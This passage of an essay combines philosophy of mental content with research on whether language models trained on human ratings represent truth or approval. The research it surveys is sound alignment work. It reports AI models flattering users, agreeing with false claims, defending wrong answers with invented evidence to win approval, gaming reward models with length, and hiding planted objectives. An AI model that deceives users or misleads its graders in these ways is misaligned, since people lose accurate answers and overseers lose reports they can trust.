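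Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined HH-RLHF again, along with two other datasets. Chatbot Arena contains votes by members of the public comparing models online, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries. The researchers used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The table gives this gap for all claims and for three kinds of claim.

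| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

For factual claims, all three sets of raters favoured agreement more strongly when the user was right than when experts disagreed or the evidence was mixed. This is some evidence that the ratings reward truth, but it is equally good evidence that they reward what raters believe. Raters presumably believed more of the valid claims too, and the datasets don't record their beliefs. The results also depend heavily on the raters and their task. In the last row, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured disagreement.

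These figures weaken the simple claim that people teach models to flatter them, but they don't refute it, because this part of the study involved no training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that raters who reward agreement because the user is usually right could still teach a model that agreement in general is rewarded. Agreement would then be a cue much like a confident tone.

### Misled or flattered?

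A rater might prefer an agreeable falsehood because it is convincing or because it is pleasant. An experiment by Sharma and colleagues comes close to separating these two reasons. They collected 266 misconceptions and prepared replies to users who held them. Some replies corrected the user and explained why, while others agreed and argued convincingly for the misconception. Crowd-workers who could not look anything up then chose between the two kinds of reply.

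The crowd-workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the more plausible misconceptions. When they preferred a false reply, it had probably convinced them rather than flattered them, since it was agreeing with someone else. This suggests that ratings reward what raters believe to be true, rather than what they approve of more generally. It doesn't show how often raters are misled in ordinary data, because the researchers had generated 4,096 false replies to each misconception and used the one that a reward model scored highest.

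The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a sycophantic reply higher than a truthful one 95 per cent of the time when the truthful reply was a bare correction. When the truthful reply included an explanation, the model usually scored it higher, although the sycophantic reply still won for 45 per cent of the hardest misconceptions. Much of the apparent preference for agreement was therefore probably a preference for a fuller answer.

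The same reward model could also make answers more truthful. The researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 replies to each misconception, and kept the one with the highest score. This produced more truthful replies than no selection did. But for the hardest misconceptions, about 75 per cent of the chosen replies were still sycophantic, compared with about 25 per cent when the selection was made by an ideal judge that always preferred truthful replies. The reward model chose better when a request for truthful answers was added to the dialogue, so it evidently had some information about truth that it normally used only in part. Choosing among finished replies changes no weights, so the experiment shows what the reward model would reinforce, not what a trained model would learn.

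### Rewarding ratings or rewarding correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* comes closer to the ideal experiment, because its researchers trained models on different rewards and compared them. In one task, a model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of such arguments, and another from votes in Chatbot Arena. In the other task, the model wrote programs and was rewarded if they passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how people check code.

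The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers within three minutes each, and 10 students to judge the programs within ten minutes. They paid more for correct judgements, so the judges had good reason to be accurate. Training barely increased the share of correct answers but substantially increased approval. The last two columns of the table show how often judges accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

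| Reward in training | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simplest program tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models had become better at defending mistakes. Their invented evidence was more convincing and their arguments more consistent. One of their programs passed 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the program the model wrote before training, but it passed every test that the student judging it tried.

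The researchers also trained models by rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed all the tests. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the models misled people far less when they were wrong. In the question-answering task, the judges were often unsure because the training had not rewarded the model for explaining its answers well.

This comparison is good evidence that the first kind of training reinforced whatever made an answer convincing. That counts against the idea that the states training strengthened most represent truth. They could instead represent what would persuade a judge, or a style of argument that usually does. For the programs, they could represent whether the code passes two simple tests. Students' verdicts correlated more closely with those tests (0.59) than with actual correctness (0.49), so in this case even the raters' approval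 partly followed a cue. The models could also have kept an earlier state that tracks the right answer, since training didn't make them much less accurate.

### Correcting for what the rater believed

Raters can also be misled in tasks that don't involve language. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters thought it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback, so the training rewarded the wrong movement.

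Lang and Forré propose interpreting feedback as a response to what the rater believed had happened. In their model, each feature the rater cares about adds to the score. The amount it adds is the degree to which the rater believes the feature is present, multiplied by how much the rater values it. Suppose the rater cares about whether the hand grasps the ball and whether it moves smoothly. If the rater gives a 5 when they believe both happened and a 4 when they believe only the grasp did, then the grasp is worth 4 and smoothness is worth 1. Developers can then reward real grasps and ignore apparent ones.

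The method fails if every video makes the rater believe in both features. A score of 5 could then mean 4 for grasping and 1 for smoothness, or the reverse, and more ratings of the same videos won't show which. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the rater's beliefs vary enough across the videos to cover the combinations of features that can occur. This result is theoretical, and they accept that nobody can specify a real rater's beliefs exactly. But if the method worked, misled raters could still provide training that rewards the truth, because their mistakes would no longer determine which answer is rewarded.

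### Longer answers

Length is a surface cue that a model can always supply. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* describes a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues, who trained a language model using a reward model based on votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The language model learned to write long, lower-quality answers. People also sometimes approve of flawed answers because they are wordy.

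Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for a true answer and half a point for every 100 extra words. A false answer that is 200 words longer than a true one gets the same score. One that is 400 words longer scores 1 point more, which gives it a 73 per cent chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula. Optimisation exploits the points for length because the language model may have no way to find the true answer to a hard question, but it can always write a longer one. The same would apply to headings or bullet points if the reward model gave points for them.

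The Stack Exchange result suggests that the internal states represent a surface cue, because answers got longer while their quality fell. But long answers often contain more explanation, and the voters may have been rewarding that. Similarly, Claude 2's reward model preferred sycophantic replies to bare corrections, but this could have been because of their length, detail or persuasiveness. Researchers could test the effect of length by adding empty sentences to an answer and seeing whether its score rises, and the effect of layout by removing only the headings. These tests would show what the reward model responds to. Training the language model again without the points given for length and layout would show how much those points had shaped it.

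### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

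This episode supports the approval interpretation more than the experiment with misconceptions does, because the users themselves gave the ratings and the model could flatter them. The update even seemed successful by the standard of approval, since users who tried it before its release appeared to like it. OpenAI released it although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy that could have stopped the launch.

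The episode is limited as evidence about function because the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI didn't report a training run that differed only in the thumbs signal. Its explanation was an early assessment of how several changes had combined. Before restoring the old model, OpenAI also reduced the problem by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. Part of the behaviour therefore depended on instructions that OpenAI could change without retraining. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that even desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects.

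### Changing the judge's instructions

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this idea about supportiveness by changing only the instructions to the judge, a language model that scored the answers of a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, during reinforcement learning. They chose 20 values that sound desirable, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. For each value, they trained one copy of the small model with the judge instructed to emphasise that value and another with the judge instructed to emphasise its opposite.

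After 1,000 steps of training, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88 per cent with the first kind of judge and 36.93 per cent with the second. The difference of 2.95 points is small, but it went in the same direction for all 20 values and grew steadily from 0.34 points after 10 steps. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. Because each pair of runs differed only in the judge's instructions, the comparison is better evidence of what training reinforced than any test of a finished assistant.

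Training reinforced agreement that the judge approved of. The judge could have approved without being misled, since its instructions for social harmony, for instance, were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The result therefore resembles the version of the thousand pairs in which raters knowingly prefer a flattering falsehood. It doesn't show whether the small model came to track the judge's approval or just agreeable wording, because the two went together throughout training.

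Even a judge with neutral instructions led to 37.89 per cent inappropriate agreement, so most of this behaviour didn't depend on what the judge's instructions emphasised. The researchers had picked values likely to encourage sycophancy. When they tried 20 randomly chosen values, the differences were in both directions.

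## Do models represent truth and approval separately?

An experiment can show what training rewarded without showing what developed inside the model. A chatbot that flatters people might no longer have a state that tracks the truth, or it might have one such state and another that makes it write what people like. Under several theories, it is easier to conclude that a state represents truth if the model has separate states for truth and approval, so evidence of separate states would remove some of the indeterminacy. Researchers have looked for such states mainly in open-weight models, whose activations anyone can read and edit.

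### Probes and interventions

Most probes use a simple formula. To estimate whether a statement that the model has just read is true, a probe takes the activations h at some point in the network and calculates

P(true) = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a direction and w · h is the strength of the state in that direction. Researchers fit w and the constant b to labelled examples, then test the probe on examples they held back. They often report the result as an AUROC, which is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random true statement than to a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

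A probe's high score shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of Othello-GPT, whose activations might have recorded only the list of moves. A probe that learned the rules of Othello could then have computed the board from that list. Millière and Buckner (2026) write in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that decoding on its own is merely correlational. They contrast it with an experiment that erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations. The model then became worse at matching verbs to their subjects, so it must have been using that information.

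Researchers can also intervene by steering, which means adding a multiple of w to the activations while the model is writing. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) show that an accurate probe can be of little use for steering. They objected to correct answers from two small models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, and measured how often each model switched to a wrong answer. In Gemma, probes on the layers that process each token separately distinguished switching from keeping the correct answer with up to 97.3 per cent accuracy, but steering with them left the switching rate at 43.9 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent without steering. In Llama, the same method reduced the rate from 51.7 to 44.4 per cent, and a random direction did almost exactly as well. Steering worked better on attention heads, the components that move information between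 tokens, where it reduced switching to 34.4 per cent in Gemma and 25.0 per cent in Llama.

### What the model knows and what a person would believe

The choice of labels raises a different problem, which *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates with an AI system guarding a diamond in an imaginary vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the system would then have to keep track of the tampering.

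The developers therefore train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that reads the system's internal computations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on scenes that are simple enough for people to label confidently. Two quite different reporters would do well:

- The direct translator converts the system's own picture of what is happening into human terms.
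- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video.

Both reporters give the same answers and get the same training loss when the human labelers are right. When the labelers are wrong, the human simulator gets the lower loss because it copies their mistake. After clever tampering, the direct translator would report that the diamond was gone, while the human simulator would report that it was safe.

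In the example of 1,000 preference pairs, the two reporters would fit the ordinary pairs equally well, but the human simulator would fit the misled-rater pairs better. A probe is a very small reporter, so it has the same problem. The best-fitting direction tracks raters' beliefs if raters supply the labels, and truth if the labels come from an atlas. If the network carries both kinds of information, someone could therefore "find" either state in it by changing the labels.

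Christiano and colleagues can assume that the system in the vault example tracks the tampering, since it needs to do so to predict the video. We can't assume the same of a language model and the truth, because the model can predict that raters will choose "Sydney" as the capital of Australia by tracking only what people usually think. Experiments have to establish whether it also tracks the truth.

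### The search for a truth direction

In 2023, several groups reported that probes could tell true statements from false ones, and that a single direction in the activations was often enough. Levinstein and Herrmann criticised this work in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2024), showing that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, according to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026). This failure is serious because a probe could label "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true just by detecting that the words often occur together. Inserting "not" makes the statement false, but the other words still go together. Bürger and colleagues later proposed that the probes failed because models represent truth in two dimensions, so a probe for a single direction can miss part of it.

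Ying and colleagues tested whether one direction represents different kinds of truth. They wrote true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. They then tried two harder cases. In one, the model changed its answer to a science or maths question after a user with an impressive biography stated a different answer. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements then went against what the user expected, so the researchers counted them as the lies.

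With the labels reversed in this way, a probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0 on the pretence, and one that tracked what the user expected would score near 1. The ordinary probes scored only about 0.55. A probe trained on the pretence scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so reversing its answers would give 0.72, which suggests that some information about literal truth remained. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on every kind of case together, it did well on all of them, so the information was present even though probes trained on plain facts had missed it.

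They also compared models before and after post-training. Before post-training, probes trained on plain statements scored 0.74 at detecting when Llama 70B and Llama 8B were giving in to a user. Afterwards, the scores were 0.62 for Llama 70B and 0.59 for Llama 8B. This is some evidence that post-training makes models represent agreement with users less like other falsehoods. But post-training uses example conversations as well as human ratings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

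The steering results fit poorly with the idea of a single truth state. Ying and colleagues steered the model on 1,024 factual questions and measured the change in the log ratio of the probability of the right answer to that of a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log ratio by 0.05 on average, which makes the ratio itself about 5 per cent larger. The general truth direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07, so it did not help the model choose true answers. The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of the specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect what the model writes.

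### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues that when a model agrees with a false claim, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it has detected the error rather than missed it. For each attention head in twelve models, Pandey measured how much the output differed between true and false statements, and how much it differed between prompts in which a user's opinion was correct and prompts in which it was wrong. In a typical model, about two-thirds of the heads whose output differed most in one comparison were also among those that differed most in the other.

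That overlap isn't very surprising, since both comparisons vary whether a claim is correct. Silencing the shared heads is more informative. When Pandey did this in Gemma 2 2B, the model's agreement with mistaken users rose from 28 to 81 per cent, while its accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69 to 70 per cent. The heads evidently reduce the model's agreement with mistaken users, but they can't be its only source of information about what is true.

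Even without post-training, Qwen2.5-1.5B had 7 shared heads among its top 15, where chance would give fewer than one. Pandey also used DPO on 1,000 preference pairs to discourage agreement with mistaken users. Such agreement fell from 28 to 2 per cent in Mistral 7B and from 52 to 28 per cent in Gemma 2 2B. After DPO, probes trained on mistaken users worked about as well on false statements as before. DPO seems to have changed how the models used the signal without removing it. On the selected-effects theory, DPO could still give an old state a new function if it helped to maintain that state. The function here would plausibly concern truth, because the answers came from a trivia dataset and not from raters' opinions.

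Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions and had the user suggest a wrong answer, which the models chose 63.7 per cent of the time on average. They then used the logit lens, which calculates from each layer's activations which answer the model would give if it stopped there. Llama 3.1 8B began to prefer the correct answer at around layers 16 to 19 when the user gave no opinion, but did not strongly prefer it at any layer when the user suggested a wrong one.

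The two findings are compatible. The logit lens shows which answer a model favours, and a model could represent that the user is wrong without ever favouring the right answer. Wang and colleagues also copied activations from a run without the opinion into a run with it, and agreement fell by 36 per cent in Llama. But they copied them at layer 32, the model's last, where the answer is nearly finished, so the experiment reveals little about where the preference came from.

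Another of their results is more relevant to approval. Users' claims of expertise made almost no difference to agreement, though a professor's opinion should have counted for more than a beginner's if the model treated opinions as evidence about the answer. Agreement was on average 13.6 per cent higher when the user wrote "I believe" than when the prompt reported what somebody else believed. Either a state that tracks what will please the user or a habit of repeating whatever follows "I believe" would produce this pattern.

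### How separate are the states?

Researchers can compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Genadi and colleagues compared their direction for giving in to a user with a "truthful" direction from earlier work. The average cosine was −0.22, so the two were mildly opposed. Steering along the truthful direction made answers more accurate but didn't stop the model from changing correct answers when a user objected. Steering against giving in reduced these changes but had little effect on accuracy. This is fairly good evidence that the model has two separate states and uses them differently.

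Pandey looked at agreement on contested questions that have no factual answer. The heads involved were often the same ones, but they wrote along a direction almost at right angles to the one for factual correctness, with an absolute cosine below 0.14. Agreement on such questions comes closer to approval, because it can't make an answer more accurate. But silencing the heads had only small and inconsistent effects on this agreement, so the direction may not control it.

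The degree of separation also varies between models. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes trained to detect agreement with users' factual errors scored 0.91 at detecting agreement with their opinions in Gemma 3 12B, but only 0.61 in Llama 3.1 8B. Some signals may also combine truth and agreement. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports that, in models that reason in writing before they answer, activations accounted for up to 74 per cent of the variation in how strongly the model favoured the correct answer over the user's wrong one. Both the truth and the user's opinion affect which answer the model leans towards, so a signal that measures this leaning reflects both.

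All these experiments test agreement with a user whose opinion is in the prompt. During training, the relevant approval comes from a rater, who may be someone else and whose opinion the model never sees. A state that detects a match between the answer and the user's words could therefore be tracking either likely approval or a feature of the text. Neander's theory would support the interpretation that it represents the feature of the text.

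### Confidence and claims before and after RLHF

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied models trained with RLHF for user satisfaction. They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced with indifference to the truth. In their main experiment, a model acted as a shop assistant for a customer who wanted a certain feature, such as an OLED screen. The model had private information showing that the cheapest product had the feature, showing that it lacked it, or leaving the question open. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature.

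| Private information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The model might have made these false claims because training had confused it about the products. To check, Liang and colleagues asked it about the same features in multiple-choice form and took the probability of its answer as its internal belief, p. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index":

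BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between p and what the model claimed, counting a positive claim as 1 and a negative one as 0. The index is close to 1 if the claims have little to do with the beliefs. It is close to 0 for an honest speaker, and also for a consistent liar, whose claims depend on the truth in reverse. After RLHF the index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had not so much become confused about the truth as stopped being committed to reporting it.

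That fits the idea of separate states. If the multiple-choice answers still reflect the private information, some state must still carry it, while something else determines what the model tells customers. However, the study measures "internal belief" by the model's answer to a differently worded question, which is also an output. RLHF used sales conversations, so it may have had less effect on how the model answers multiple-choice questions. The model would then have learned to respond differently to the two kinds of prompt, and there might be no state tracking the truth while it was talking to a customer. To test this, researchers could train a probe to detect whether a product has the feature and apply it when the model falsely claims that it does.

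### A model with false beliefs about its graders

*Diff Mining* (2026) describes a 2025 auditing exercise in which Marks and colleagues came closer to studying approval itself. They trained a model to have 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, then trained it further to hide them. One false belief was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. Other researchers then had to discover the model's hidden objective.

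*Diff Mining* tests a newer method on this model. The method finds the tokens whose scores fine-tuning changed most. These included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another of the false beliefs. Several of the top tokens were "AI", which matches the theme connecting all 52.

The exercise bears on the philosophical question because it separates approval from its cue in a new way. Suppose a state makes the model add chocolate to a soup recipe. The state is inaccurate if it represents what reward models like, since they have no such preference, but not if it only detects opportunities to add chocolate. The list of tokens can't settle which description is right, because it shows what the fine-tuning was about, not how the model uses any internal state. The developers planted these beliefs on purpose, so the model is evidence that a network can carry information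 about its graders, but not that ordinary ratings lead it to do so.

### What a successful probe proves

A probe may find information about truth in an internal state even if training never selected the model to carry it, just as a doctor can learn about a heart's valves from its sound, although making that sound isn't the heart's function. Intervening on the state adds evidence that later layers use it, but doesn't show why training strengthened or kept that use.

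Testing a probe also requires independent evidence of what the model believes, because a model trained to state a falsehood might believe it or might produce it as a reflex. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them believed anything contrary to what they wrote.

They therefore trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs showed up in their written reasoning and affected other tasks. One of these models believed that the user was female. It denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly, but used feminine forms when translating a sentence about going to the bakery into French. Lie detectors based on activations or output probabilities had a median accuracy of 81 to 85 per cent when a prompt told an ordinary model to lie. On the 13 trained models, this fell to between 50 and 65 per cent,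 where guessing would score 50. The detectors may have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie more than the belief behind a lie.

Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is partly circular. To show that a model secretly believes something, researchers must already have some way to detect it, so they can study only models whose lies are detectable somehow.

### A test that could separate them

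A better test would use answers for which truth, rater belief and approval differ. These differences must also be reflected in the text or in what the model has learned, since identical text produces identical activations. In the table, the raters share the common misconception about Australia, know the capital of France, and like answers that agree with the user.

| Answer | True | Raters believe it | Raters approve |
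|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris" | yes | yes | yes |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra" | yes | no | no |
| "The capital of Australia is Sydney" | no | yes | yes |
| "You're right, the capital of France is Lyon" | no | no | yes |

Researchers would need many questions of each kind, and a record of what the raters believed before they saw any answers. They should keep only questions that the model answers correctly when nothing in the prompt encourages an error, as Cooney and colleagues did in one of their tests. They should also include users who are right, so that agreeing with the user isn't always wrong. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) does this with arithmetic. A user believes that 18 − 12 is 6, or that it is 5, and the model may agree or disagree. In some cases the model also praises the question, so praise can vary separately from agreement.

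The researchers would then train one probe for each column of the table and test it on subjects absent from its training data. A truth probe that only detected popular opinion would fail on new misconceptions. If all three probes succeeded, the model would carry all three kinds of information. Steering the model along each probe's direction would show whether its answers moved towards what is true, what raters believe or what they like.

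To find out a state's function, the researchers could train two copies of the model on the same pairs of answers, one labelled with the raters' choices and the other with the true answers. They would repeat the steering at intervals during training to see which states gained influence. If a state gained influence only in the copy trained on raters' choices, tracking the truth could not explain the gain. A state that gained influence in both copies would be harder to interpret. Raters believe most true answers, so the state could have gained influence in the first copy by tracking either truth or approval.

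## Must such a state have one determinate content?

Millikan, Neander and most of their critics want a theory to give each state a single content. Karl Bergman thinks this requirement may be too strong. On a view Bergman calls indeterminacy realism, some representations have no single content, so a theory that doesn't give them one describes them correctly. If this is true of the frog's state, it might also be true of a state shaped by ratings. In that case, no fact would settle whether the state represents truth, what raters believe or a confident tone.

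### The case for leaving the frog's state open

In 2021, Bergman defended the view by comparing the frog's state to vague words such as "bald". Nobody can say exactly how much hair a man must lose to be bald, but the word is still useful because it plainly doesn't apply to a man with a full head of hair.

A puzzle from Saul Kripke raises a more damaging kind of indeterminacy. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Their past use of "plus" fits addition, but it fits equally well any rule that matches addition for those numbers and gives different answers for larger ones. If past use alone determined the meaning of "plus", any answer to 60 + 60 would be as good as any other.

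Bergman argues that the frog's state is more like the vague word "bald". Its history is compatible with the contents "fly", "food" and "small, dark, moving thing", but rules out pellets and distant helicopters. The possible contents can also be ordered, from what the frog's eye can pick out to what benefits the frog. A frog that understood language would still know where to aim its tongue if it heard a sentence that could mean either "there is a fly over there" or "there is a small, dark, moving thing over there".

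In *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman (2024) no longer relies on vagueness. "Tall" doesn't have a definite list of exact contents, such as "at least 179.9 centimetres", "at least 180.0" and "at least 180.1", because the list would have to begin and end at exact heights, and "tall" has no exact boundaries of that kind. The frog's state, by contrast, definitely meets the conditions for several contents. Bergman concludes that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon.

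Bergman also argues, without relying on the comparison, from a disagreement among philosophers. They disagree about which content a theory should give the frog's state, as well as how the theory should arrive at it. One reasonable idea is that content should make sense of an animal's behaviour, which favours food. Another is that content should reflect what the animal can tell apart, which favours something small, dark and moving. Bergman thinks the best explanation of the stalemate is that both sides are right. When an ancestral frog fed successfully, there was a speck, an insect and a meal, and a frog's snap today can resemble that success in any of these respects. On this view, each respect sets a standard for the state, so the state has several contents at once.

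### What it costs

Philosophers expect a state's single content to set a standard for error, make sense of behaviour and identify what the state carries information about. Bergman asks whether a list of contents can do all three.

If the content is a list, error is a matter of degree. A frog that snaps at a pellet is right that something small and dark is moving past, but wrong that it is an insect. Bergman thinks a list does the other two jobs better than any single content. The snap makes more sense if an insect is there, but the state is better evidence of a speck, so listing both tells us more. The two contents can work together because specks in the frog's habitat are typically insects. A list containing both "an insect" and "no insect" could do neither job.

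One drawback is that a state's correctness is no longer the same as its truth, because philosophers usually treat truth as all or nothing. Bergman accepts this, but admits that a realist about indeterminacy then has to explain how people can call particular thoughts and sentences true. Another drawback is that the simplest version of the theory allows contents that hardly anyone wants, such as the image on the frog's retina. Bergman leaves open whether to accept these contents or adopt a narrower theory.

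The list could even include "an insect until some future date, and a pellet after that", which fits every past success. Bergman relies on a distinction between natural and artificial resemblances to exclude it, and other areas of philosophy also need that distinction.

In a footnote to the 2025 version of their paper, by contrast, Coelho Mollo and Millière call worries about determinacy misguided once philosophers treat theories of content as scientific theories. That is reasonable for the frog, since biologists can explain its feeding without settling the philosophers' dispute. But Coelho Mollo and Millière also want to say that a chatbot's inventions can be errors. If it is unsettled whether a state represents what is true or what raters believe, it is also unsettled whether the state is in error when it favours an invention that raters believe.

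### When the standards conflict

A biologist who can't decide whether a frog's internal state represents "food" or "small, dark, moving thing" can still predict that the frog will snap, because in a pond both descriptions usually apply. In ordinary use of a chatbot, however, people can approve of an answer that is false, as when they believe a well-argued mistake. The distinction also matters more for a chatbot because people rely on its answers.

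Another difference between the frog and the model doesn't depend on how often truth and approval diverge. A frog can meet every standard proposed for it by snapping only at edible specks, but when a question misleads raters, no answer can be both true and approved. Also, pellets never fed an ancestral frog, whereas false answers that raters believed did help to strengthen the model's state.

Bergman's requirement that the contents on a list be compatible doesn't exclude this combination, since an answer can be both true and believed. But on the misled-rater pairs, the two contents require opposite answers.

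To see how much depends on the choice, suppose that the same state is strong while a model writes each of three answers about Australia's capital:

- "It might be Sydney", which most raters believe.
- "It might be Canberra", which few raters believe.
- "The capital is definitely Melbourne", with a heading and bullet points, which few raters believe.

The table shows whether the state misrepresents, depending on its content.

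| Answer | Truth | Rater belief | Surface cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular falsehood ("Sydney") | misrepresents | correct | misrepresents |
| Unpopular truth ("Canberra") | correct | misrepresents | misrepresents |
| False answer with every surface cue ("Melbourne") | misrepresents | misrepresents | correct |

A state with all three contents would be right in one respect and wrong in two for each of the three answers, so the answers would be equally bad by degree of error alone. We can distinguish them only by which standard each one meets, and we have to decide which standard matters before we can say which answer is the real mistake.

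Bergman could reply that the table contains all the information anyone needs. Ordinary judgements sometimes have a similar structure. Bergman cites the philosopher Gunnar Björnsson's view that a judgement that rain is likely has two contents, that it will rain and that the evidence supports this. If the day stays dry despite good evidence for rain, the judgement was wrong about the rain but right about the evidence. People handle this by calling the forecaster reasonable but mistaken.

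This reply works for explanation, because if we know that a state follows raters' beliefs and matches the truth on most questions, we can predict which answers it will favour. But the reply doesn't establish that favouring a popular falsehood is simply an error, which is what most people want to say about a chatbot that names the wrong capital. On this theory, we have to decide for ourselves that truth is the standard that matters.

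Bergman suggests that practical interests might explain why researchers usually mention only one content. The idea comes from Frances Egan, who treats attributions of content as tools for understanding a system. Someone studying how frogs survive might say that a frog's internal state represents insects, while someone studying frog vision might say that it represents specks. Bergman adds that researchers must choose from contents the state really has.

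Mace and Roskies argue in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that researchers can't leave such choices until after they have identified the physical state, because neuroscientists find the state partly by assuming a content for it. Egan agrees in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that neuroscientists have to look for some experimental variable, such as a feature of the stimulus. The same is true of probes, since the labels help determine which direction a probe finds. Researchers who assume different contents may therefore be describing different states.

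### Does truth always belong on the list?

Accepting indeterminacy doesn't guarantee that truth is one of a state's contents. Bergman proposes ranking a list of contents by Martínez's two measures, which are how often the state would be correct and how much a correct state would be worth. For the frog, "small, dark, moving thing" does better on the first measure and "food" does better on the second.

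The table shows both measures for the example of 1,000 preference pairs. The first figure in each cell is how often the state would be correct. The second is how often raters preferred the favoured answer when the state was correct.

| What the state tracks | If it is about truth | If it is about rater belief | If it is about confident tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 100%, 90% | 90%, 100% | 74%, 97% |
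| Rater belief | 90%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 80%, 100% |
| Confident tone | 74%, 97% | 80%, 100% | 100%, 80% |

The state that tracks truth is in the same position as the frog's. Truth does better on the first measure and rater belief does better on the second, so there is a case for leaving the state's content open. For the state that tracks rater belief, no other content does better on either measure. For the state that tracks tone, the choice is between tone and rater belief, because truth does worse than rater belief on both measures.

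These measures suggest that the model's states aren't all indeterminate in the same way, and that truth is a strong candidate for a state's content only if the state already tracks truth well. Bergman doesn't use them to rule out possible contents, however.

The argument from disagreement is also weaker for models. Philosophers who disagree about the frog mostly accept the same account of how it catches flies, whereas those who disagree about language models often don't know which states a model has or which of them training strengthened. Better evidence might resolve some of this disagreement, so their disagreement is not a good reason to think the question has no answer.

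### States that work like beliefs

Bergman doesn't want the view to apply to human beliefs. Most philosophers think the belief that Canberra is Australia's capital has a definite content, whatever they think about the contents of frogs' mental states. Bergman argues that beliefs get definite contents from their connections to many other states.

To illustrate the effect of learning, Bergman imagines a frog that can learn to ignore a speck just after hearing the pop of an air gun, because pellets are unpleasant to swallow. If the frog's state were about specks, this frog would have learned to miss what it was supposed to detect. It is more natural to say that the state was about food all along and the frog has become better at finding it.

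The same reasoning could count against the view that a model's state represents truth. Suppose that ratings teach a model to stop favouring true answers that raters reject. The model has then learned to make mistakes if its state was about truth, but has become more accurate, like the frog, if the state was about what raters believe. Bergman credits Peter Schulte with another possibility, that the content changes as the state's usual triggers change. The model's state might then have started out being about truth and come to be about what raters believe.

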